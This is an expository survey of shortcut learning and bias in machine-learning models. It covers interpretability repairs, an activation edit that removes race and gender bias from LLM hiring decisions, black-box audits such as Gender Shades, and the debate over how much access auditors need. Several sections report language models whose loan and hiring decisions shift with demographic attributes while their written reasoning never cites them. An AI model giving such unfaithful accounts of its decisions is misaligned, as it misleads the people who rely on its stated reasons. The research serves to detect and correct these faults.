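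To find out why, the researchers used a version of relevance propagation that explains similarity instead of classification. The similarity of two images $x$ and $x'$ is the dot product of their representations, $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle$, and the method divides this number among pairs of patches, one from each image. In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays they show, the similarity came from lettering on both images. The analysis needed neither the diagnoses nor a record of each image's source, whereas splitting the test score by source requires both.

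Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. PubMedCLIP and CLIP, the general-purpose model it comes from, learn to match pictures with text, and lettering in a picture often helps them do this. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learn to match crops of the same picture. A person in the middle of the picture usually appears in both crops, so these models represent people strongly. In photographs of fish that also showed people, all three general-purpose models responded to the people and not to the fish.

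The researchers then trained classifiers on these representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They retested the truck classifiers after adding the same logo to every picture, so that a logo no longer indicated a garbage truck. They retested the fish classifiers on a balanced set of pictures that all contained people.

| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish | Fish, all pictures with people |
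|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

A classifier built on a foundation model works from the model's representation of an image, not the image itself. If that representation holds plenty of information about lettering and little about lungs, every classifier built on it starts with that disadvantage. These classifiers all inherit the distorted representation, but not necessarily the shortcut, because lettering only causes errors in tasks where it happens to correlate with the answer. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, warns that the fault can spread to all the specialised models built on a foundation model. Kauffmann and colleagues write more cautiously that later models "may inherit"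 the effect.

When models share a fault, the same repair can work for all of them. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed about the same.

Their last example complicates the argument for readable models. Factories use anomaly detectors to find defective products, and the simplest detector in the study scores a photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar photographs of flawless products. Anyone can read that one-line rule, but relevance propagation showed that the scores depended partly on fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such noise, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from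 4% to 26%. Slightly blurring the input restored the detector's original overall performance. Reading the rule would not have been enough to foresee this problem, because the noise was in the photographs.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported shortcuts in every anomaly detector it examined. Kauffmann and colleagues nevertheless describe their later study as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning (learning without labels).

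### Features inside the model

A heatmap shows which parts of an input influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. If it highlights a first name on a CV, the model might be responding to gender, ethnicity, age or an unusual spelling. Examining the model's internal activations might show which, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little.

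A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that translates activations into a more readable form. It rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a longer list $z$ and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training reduces the rebuilding error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ while keeping the number of non-zero entries small. Each entry of $z$ is a sparse feature. Because only a few features are active at once, many of them have a recognisable meaning, such as female pronouns. Researchers work out this meaning by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most.

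Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a shortcut from an occupation classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On biographies without this pattern, it was right only a little more than 60% of the time. The researchers then traced which sparse features influenced its answers, examined them, and switched off those that concerned gender. Accuracy rose to nearly 90%, and after some retraining the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data.

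Splitting a test set into subgroups fails here because the training data contained no female professors and no male nurses. The repair didn't require such examples, but it did require people who could recognise a feature as irrelevant to the job. That was easy in this case because the researchers had created the link with gender themselves and knew what to look for.

### Removing race and gender from a hiring decision

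Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a related idea to language models that screen job applicants. They took real CVs from information technology and made counterfactual pairs by changing the name and pronouns to suggest a black or white candidate, or a man or a woman. They then prompted the model for an interview decision on each CV and measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the two versions.

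Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove such differences. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with simple prompts. They used four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The racial gap was below 2 percentage points across the four open-weight models they tested (models whose weights anyone can download).

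The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by naming the employer, for example Meta or General Motors, and adding text about company culture from its public careers page. Some versions also said that the job was highly competitive and that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Differences of up to 12 points appeared, even though the anti-bias instructions were still in the prompts. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included the Meta text and they answered only yes or no.

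Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Studies of hiring models disagree on the direction of such gaps. The text from Meta included remarks about diversity that might have explained the result, but the gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted those remarks.

The gaps also depended on details that an employer would have little reason to think about. When the commercial models wrote a short justification before answering, the gap under the Meta prompt vanished. It came back when the researchers added the instruction to be highly selective. So an employer who tested one version of a prompt could not rely on the result after changing a sentence.

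Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signals changed, and found no mention there either. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated grounds that her government and military experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Researchers call a factor an unverbalized bias when it shifts a model's decisions but does not appear as a reason in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

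#### The edit

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations instead. They took a separate, synthetic set of decision prompts and recorded the activations for prompts about white people and for prompts about black people. For each layer of the model, they computed the two averages, $r_+$ and $r_-$. The difference between the averages gives a direction, which they divided entry by entry by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations and scaled to length one:

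$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. They computed a gender direction in the same way. Next they found the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$$

When the model reads a CV, the edit moves every activation $v$ to that midpoint along the race and gender directions:

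$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the white average is 3 along the race direction and the black average is 1, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 up by 0.9. Both end at 2, which leaves later layers no difference to use along this direction, and their values in all perpendicular directions stay the same. The edit applies to every word and every layer while the model runs, and it requires no retraining.

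Setting the values to zero would have been simpler than using the midpoint. In early trials this worked for two of the models but badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, some of which could no longer give a valid answer. Zero may be far from any value a model normally produces, whereas the midpoint lies between two typical ones.

With the edit, the gaps in the four open-weight models usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The most convincing part of this result is how well it transferred. The directions came from short synthetic prompts, but they worked on real CVs with company descriptions. They also worked on CVs that had no names but listed membership of an alumni network, either at a historically black college such as Howard or at a mostly white university such as Georgetown. Without the edit, that line alone was enough to shift the decisions, so deleting names would not have removed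 the bias. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and transferred poorly between prompts.

#### What the edit costs

The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates it accepted under the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
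|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss in general ability is negligible for two models and noticeable for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If the edit had only brought two groups to a rate between their old ones, the average could have moved by at most half the gap. The largest gap they report for any single prompt is 15 points, which would allow a rise of at most 7.5. The edit evidently also made the model more lenient in general, which an employer might not mind but would want to know.

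A more serious limit is that the edit requires access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks therefore could not try it on the three commercial models, and an employer who rents such a model can't apply the edit without the provider's help. Karvonen and Marks also had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. The same procedure would work for age or disability only if someone thought to look for them and collected suitable examples.

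The researchers tried to use models' internals to predict bias that simple prompts had not revealed. Among models that appeared unbiased under simple prompts, those with more race- and gender-related sparse features influencing the decision tended to show larger gaps under realistic prompts. But the researchers had few models to compare and many ways to run the analysis, so they drew no firm conclusion.

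### How well the repairs work

Most of these repairs come from papers that introduced the method, and researchers usually choose conditions that suit their own method. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on the same faulty image classifiers, under deliberately difficult conditions. In most of their datasets, the cue matched the label in 98% of the pictures in at least one class, and the 800 training pictures included only eight from each of the rare groups that broke the pattern.

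Two of the methods, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, don't rely on explanations. DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which all groups are the same size. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to whichever group it does worst on. P-ClArC, like the edit to the hiring models, finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to the cue and moves every picture's activations to the same point along it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

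Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters a picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the prediction changed to "smiling" only because the watermark is bolder, the expert says no, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This gradually adds examples of groups that are rare in the data.

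The table shows accuracy averaged over four groups (each of the two classes, with and without the cue). Where the data came in two versions, the table shows results for the version in which the cue was tied to both classes.

| Task (and misleading cue) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
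| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The methods based on explanations generally did better, and CFKD came first in six of the nine cases in the full study. There are reasons to be careful with that ranking. Bender helped invent CFKD. In place of a human expert, the study used a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation, which a hospital with this problem wouldn't have. A real expert would have to make about 4,000 judgements, one for each of four altered versions of 1,000 pictures. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures, whereas it normally uses data that the classifier hasn't seen.

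No method did best in every test. In the second version of the cancer data, where the hospital's colour cast was tied to only one class, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR, the simplest method, raised average accuracy to 81.8%.

All the methods except CFKD need labels showing which training pictures contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender used labels from heatmap clustering instead of the true ones, the results were usually worse. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's score, so a correction based on poor labels can be worse than leaving the model alone.

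### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the diagnosis. They worked with vision transformers, a common type of image network, and translated the activations into sparse features using a tool that also learns how features in earlier layers contribute to later ones. The result is a concept circuit, a map whose points are features, such as "wheels" or "school bus", and whose links show how strongly one feature feeds another. A link's raw weight can be large even between features that never occur together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by how often both are active:

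$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_s > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\big]\; w_{s \to t}$$

Here $w_{s \to t}$ is the raw weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations. To check that the links matter, the researchers disabled the ten most important features for each of 50 classes. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random features did not lower accuracy. In DINO, another vision model, accuracy fell only from 76% to 62%.

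For each feature, the search for shortcuts compares the strength of its link to a class with how often it appears in pictures of that class. A strong link to a feature that rarely appears suggests a shortcut. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on two classes. The search picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", and both match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found with the help of human inspection. The result is promising, but a test on two classes with known answers gives little evidence of how many shortcuts the search would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. People still have to interpret the features.

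The rule can also let spurious features through, because it classes a feature as causal if the link is strong and the feature appears often. In the hospital example, 450 of the 500 sick patients had the first hospital's mark on their X-rays, so a search on those images would probably classify the mark as a legitimate sign of illness. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining pictures from three collections, in the hope that a cue common in one is rarer in the others. This is external validation again, and it likewise fails if all the collections share the cue.

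The researchers also used concept circuits to repair a classifier for the waterbird and landbird photographs. They compared the features active in pictures with water backgrounds to those active in pictures with land backgrounds, kept the ones common to both, and disabled the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for the best earlier method they tested, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. The method selected features automatically, but it started from pictures sorted by background, so somebody had already identified the background as the misleading cue.

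## The case for testing what the model does

Most of the repairs described so far require a model's weights, which companies that sell access to their models rarely share. Some researchers argue that outsiders can learn a great deal without the weights. Biased decisions appear in a model's outputs, so anyone who can submit inputs and see the results can look for them. The same test works on a one-line rule and on a network with billions of weights.

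### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold these services to software developers, Megvii under the name Face++. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy on any standard test and did not mention the training data. The researchers could only submit photographs and read the answers.

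Existing collections of faces were poorly suited to the question. In one from the US government, only 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin, so a service could fail on most of them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Women with darker skin made up 21% of this collection.

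| Error rate (%) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of "female" answers that were wrong. But the published numbers are consistent with each other only if the rate is the share of each group that a service misclassified, so the table should be read that way.

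Microsoft's service was correct for 94% of the people overall but misclassified one in five of the darker-skinned women. Across the three services, they accounted for between 61% and 72% of all errors.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and included people with lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's service misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and made no other mistakes. The other two services misclassified between 33% and 36% of the same women. This is good evidence that photo quality was not the main cause, although only about 27 of the South Africans were women with lighter skin.

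*Gender Shades* shows that accuracy differed between groups, but not what the services were responding to. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. If a service had learned to treat long hair as the sign of a woman, for example, it would fail on women with short hair whatever their skin colour. A table of results by skin type could not distinguish that failure from difficulty with dark skin itself.

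The companies improved their services anyway. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft said it had cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, it had expanded its training and test data, started collecting more diverse pictures and improved the classifier.

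Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31% of the darker women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. This suggests that publishing the results pushed the named companies to act, though two companies make a small comparison group.

### Changing one thing at a time

The people in *Gender Shades* differed in much more than skin type and sex. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem, because only the altered attribute can explain a consistent difference in the decisions. They are easy to make from text, but it is much harder to change someone's apparent skin colour in a photograph without changing anything else.

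Somebody still has to choose which attribute to change, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that automates this choice and the rest of the test. It looks for biases that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning, and needs only black-box access if the model writes that reasoning out.

The pipeline sorts a set of inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing any of the tested model's answers, and suggests attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, it also writes instructions for adding the attribute to an input, removing it, and recognising it in the tested model's reasoning. For gender, the edits might swap pronouns or change "Neil" to "Neila". Another language model rejects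 any attribute whose edits also change something else. This step eliminated 42% of the attributes.

The tested model then answers the original inputs, and the pipeline drops any attribute cited as a reason in more than 30% of the answers, since it is not hidden. The remaining attributes go through several rounds of testing, starting with 200 inputs and doubling the number each time. In every round, the tested model decides on two versions of each input, one with the attribute and one without. When the two decisions differ, a language model checks whether the reasoning cited the attribute, and the pipeline again drops attributes cited in more than 30% of cases. Dismissing an attribute as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but only repeating a detail from the application does not.

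To save money, the pipeline stops testing an attribute early if the evidence is already very strong, or if the attribute has less than a 1% chance of reaching statistical significance. This cuts the number of queries by about a third.

### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate an unverbalized bias with two versions of Miguel Garcia's loan application, which differed only in a sentence about his religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer mentioned religion as a reason.

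This pair alone proves little, because a language model can give two different answers to the same application. The stronger evidence is that the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision flipped. The example also shows a weakness of automatic editing. One version made Garcia a Hindu, and the model may have been reacting partly to the unlikely combination of that religion with a Hispanic name.

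### Telling a bias from noise

The pipeline uses McNemar's test to decide whether flipped decisions are more than chance. Suppose an investigator submits 1,336 CVs, the number in the hiring task, each with and without the attribute. The model accepts only the version with the attribute in 60 pairs, and only the version without it in 30. Both versions get the same decision in the other 1,246 pairs, so they don't count in the test.

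If the attribute made no difference, each of the 90 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips in one direction and $c$ in the other, McNemar's statistic measures how far the split is from even:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time, so $p \approx 0.0016$. The size of the effect is a separate number, the difference between the two acceptance rates:

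$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{60-30}{1336} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

An investigator who tests many attributes will find some apparent biases by chance. Testing 20 harmless attributes at the usual threshold of 0.05 produces one false alarm on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of attributes, which gives $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. The result above, with 60 and 30 flips, passes this threshold but would fail if 40 attributes were tested, because the threshold would then be 0.00125. Testing more attributes therefore covers more possible biases but makes each small effect harder to confirm.

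The same formula shows roughly how noisy the real data are. Arcuschin and colleagues report $p = 9.15 \times 10^{-7}$ for the effect of religion. With the difference of 3.7 points, that implies roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it.

McNemar's test only detects a net effect in one direction. If an attribute got 60 applicants an interview and prevented 60 others from getting one, the statistic would be zero, and the investigator would have to examine the two sets of applicants separately to notice these effects.

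### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whom to interview for a software engineering job, which of 2,500 loan applications to approve, and which of 1,500 university applicants to admit. The CVs were those Karvonen and Marks had used, and the loan and university applications were synthetic. The table lists the attributes that raised acceptance but that the models did not give as reasons.

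| Task | Attribute that raised acceptance | Models affected (of 7) | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name, pronouns or other marker | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or affiliation suggesting a black candidate | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
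| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial minority | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority. The hiring results agree with those of Karvonen and Marks, although the effects are smaller. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to the written reasoning, which also reduced bias in the earlier study. They tested only one occupation, so the direction might be different for others, such as nursing.

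The most useful results are those that an audit limited to race and gender would miss. QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to the extra language. Both Gemma models preferred loan applications in formal English. These effects mostly did not carry over between tasks, so a bank could not have predicted them from a hiring test.

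These are all biases in the measurement sense. Some people might defend a preference for fluent English in university admissions, and the pipeline can't determine whether they are right.

A model can also be missing from a row of the table because it cited the attribute openly. The pipeline found no unverbalized biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, but it had dropped 87% of its candidate attributes because Grok mentioned them so often. In one case, Grok wrote that an applicant named Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. In the loan task, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The pipeline counts that as disclosure, which seems too generous, because a model can call something irrelevant and still be influenced by it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter removes too much in such cases.

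#### How far to trust it

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the pipeline on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour 20 attributes, either secretly or openly. The pipeline caught 34 of the 40 secret biases, always with the right direction, and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. When they ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found the gender bias every time but the preference for proficient English only four times, so a single run can miss a real effect.

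The check on the reasoning is less exact. The language model that performed it agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 samples. In most of its mistakes, it reported a disclosure where the humans found none, which makes the test miss biases rather than report false ones.

Only 67% of the effects reported in the paper have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is puzzling because all of them passed a significance test much stricter than 5%. Intervals that ignored the pairing of the inputs would produce this mismatch. The main pattern holds whatever the explanation, because it recurs across models and tasks, but an isolated effect of two points deserves some caution.

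The pipeline also can't find an attribute that no language model suggests. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend adding suggestions from people who know the field.

### From patterns in the data to reliance in the model

Investigators with the training data can search it for candidate spurious correlations. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. One of their tasks was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains "never", but a model trained on these pairs might still ignore the word.

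In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a short piece of code, such as a check for the word "never". A computer can then run the check on every example. The method keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

Next come two tests of the classifier. If it relies on "never", it should wrongly predict "contradiction" unusually often for pairs that contain the word but are not contradictions. If it does, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving how the two sentences relate. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The classifier has learned a shortcut if its probability for the suspect label falls consistently after the edit:

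$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j)\Big) < 0$$

Here $m$ is the number of edited examples, $x_j$ is an original example and $y$ is the suspect label. This measure can detect a shift too small to change the decision, but the investigator needs the model's probabilities, not just its answers.

Of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on MNLI, the language model BERT used nine and the later RoBERTa used six. Both models were trained on the same data, but BERT relied on patterns linked to contradiction that RoBERTa did not use. In film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found suspicious patterns in the data but no model that used them, and trying to correct for the patterns didn't help. So even a complete list of the spurious correlations in a dataset would not show which shortcuts a model had learned.

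Ravuru and Srivastava also used the code to sort training examples into groups, then applied deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a model's last layer. In a task on toxic online comments, accuracy on the worst subgroup reached 70.1%, the same as with labels added by hand. Retraining requires access to the model's weights, but most of the diagnosis can be done without it.

### How much access auditors need

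Most of these investigators worked with whatever access they could get, but lawmakers who want companies to submit to audits have to decide what access to require. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and that it is often a good basis for an audit. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should get much more access when the aim is close scrutiny.

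Cen and Alur compare access to the finished model with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights. The last three can each reveal a problem, such as a group missing from the data. But D'Amour and colleagues showed with their 100 versions of BERT that the same data and procedure can produce many different models, so only tests on the finished model can establish how it behaves.

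Black-box tests have practical advantages too. Auditors can use the same test on different kinds of model, run it before a company deploys the model, and include situations that have not yet arisen. The company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets or personal data. Cen and Alur add that software is easier to audit than people. A recruiter who knows an auditor is watching can pretend to be impartial, whereas the results of a black-box test are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

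"Guaranteed" is too strong, because the results are faithful only to the version, prompts and inputs that the auditor used. Karvonen and Marks saw racial gaps appear when they added a few sentences about the employer, so an auditor who tested only a short prompt would have missed them. A company could also give the auditor a different model from the one it sells, which Cen and Alur themselves list as an unsolved problem.

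Casper and colleagues see the number of possible inputs as the main difficulty with black-box tests. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them, and they choose which ones to try based on what they expect to find. A system might pass a simple test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. If a product combines a model with a separate output filter, black-box tests can't examine the model alone.

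With white-box access, an auditor can search for inputs that make the model fail by using its gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. The auditor can also inspect the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell users what they want to hear, depending on their politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence that the chatbot treats both equally than any number of sample conversations.

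That evidence will rarely be available, though. A language model that understands a conversation will usually represent what the user has said about politics, but finding that information in the model doesn't prove that the model uses it in its answers. If a classifier doesn't find the information, the classifier could be too weak. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for reading activations are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

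They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. In the hypothetical X-ray example, an auditor with the training data would have seen that the two hospitals had very different shares of sick patients, which is a reason to test whether the model relies on the mark.

Companies may object that so much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could keep the weights on their own servers and let auditors run analyses remotely, or bring auditors into a secure room on site. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under comparable rules. But making remote access both flexible and secure is still an unsolved technical problem, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

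The two papers agree more than you might expect from their titles. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and they cite Casper and colleagues' point that other kinds of access can be more informative about how to fix a fault. Cen and Alur still doubt that auditors need access to the whole training process, because a test tailored to the inner workings of each system would be hard to standardise or repeat on a large scale.

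The evidence so far supports black-box testing for detection. *Gender Shades* and the automated pipeline found biases in commercial products without access to the models' weights, and better prompts revealed even the gaps that simple prompts had hidden. On diagnosis and repair, the evidence supports Casper and colleagues. Arcuschin and colleagues say they can't trace from outside the model how an attribute affects a decision, and Karvonen and Marks could not apply their edit to the commercial models.

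#### Who has to prove what

A test that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a test of a requirement $g$ that a model $f$ meets when $g(f) \le 0$. If the acceptance rates of two groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ may differ by at most $\eta$, the requirement is

$$g(f) = \big|\,P(\text{accept} \mid G_1) - P(\text{accept} \mid G_2)\,\big| - \eta$$

An auditor can presume that the model complies until the evidence shows otherwise, or presume that it doesn't. The choice matters when the evidence is weak. Suppose 50 decisions in the 1,336 pairs of CVs had flipped one way and 40 the other, and the rules allowed a difference of one percentage point between the two versions. The estimated effect is 0.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.1. Because that interval includes values both within and above the limit, an auditor who presumes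 compliance would have to pass the model, while one who presumes a breach could not pass it.

Cen and Alur point out that New York City's law on hiring software requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying whether auditors should presume compliance or a breach. If auditors presume compliance, an employer gains by handing over as little data as possible, because too little data can never prove a breach. The employer would need to supply enough evidence to clear its software if auditors presumed a breach.

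## The case that data, labels and institutions are at fault

Most audits compare a model's answers with a standard, usually the label. If the label is wrong, a model can pass the audit and still treat people badly. Some researchers therefore think people make the decisive mistakes, both when they choose the data and the label before training and when they decide afterwards what happens to somebody with a high score. On this view, even a model that anyone could read would repeat those mistakes.

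### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who should join. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, as applied at a large academic hospital.

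The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to produce a risk score for the next year. The claims data covered age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

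A score $R$ is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome $Y$ if, at every score $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R = r, \text{black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R = r, \text{white}]$$

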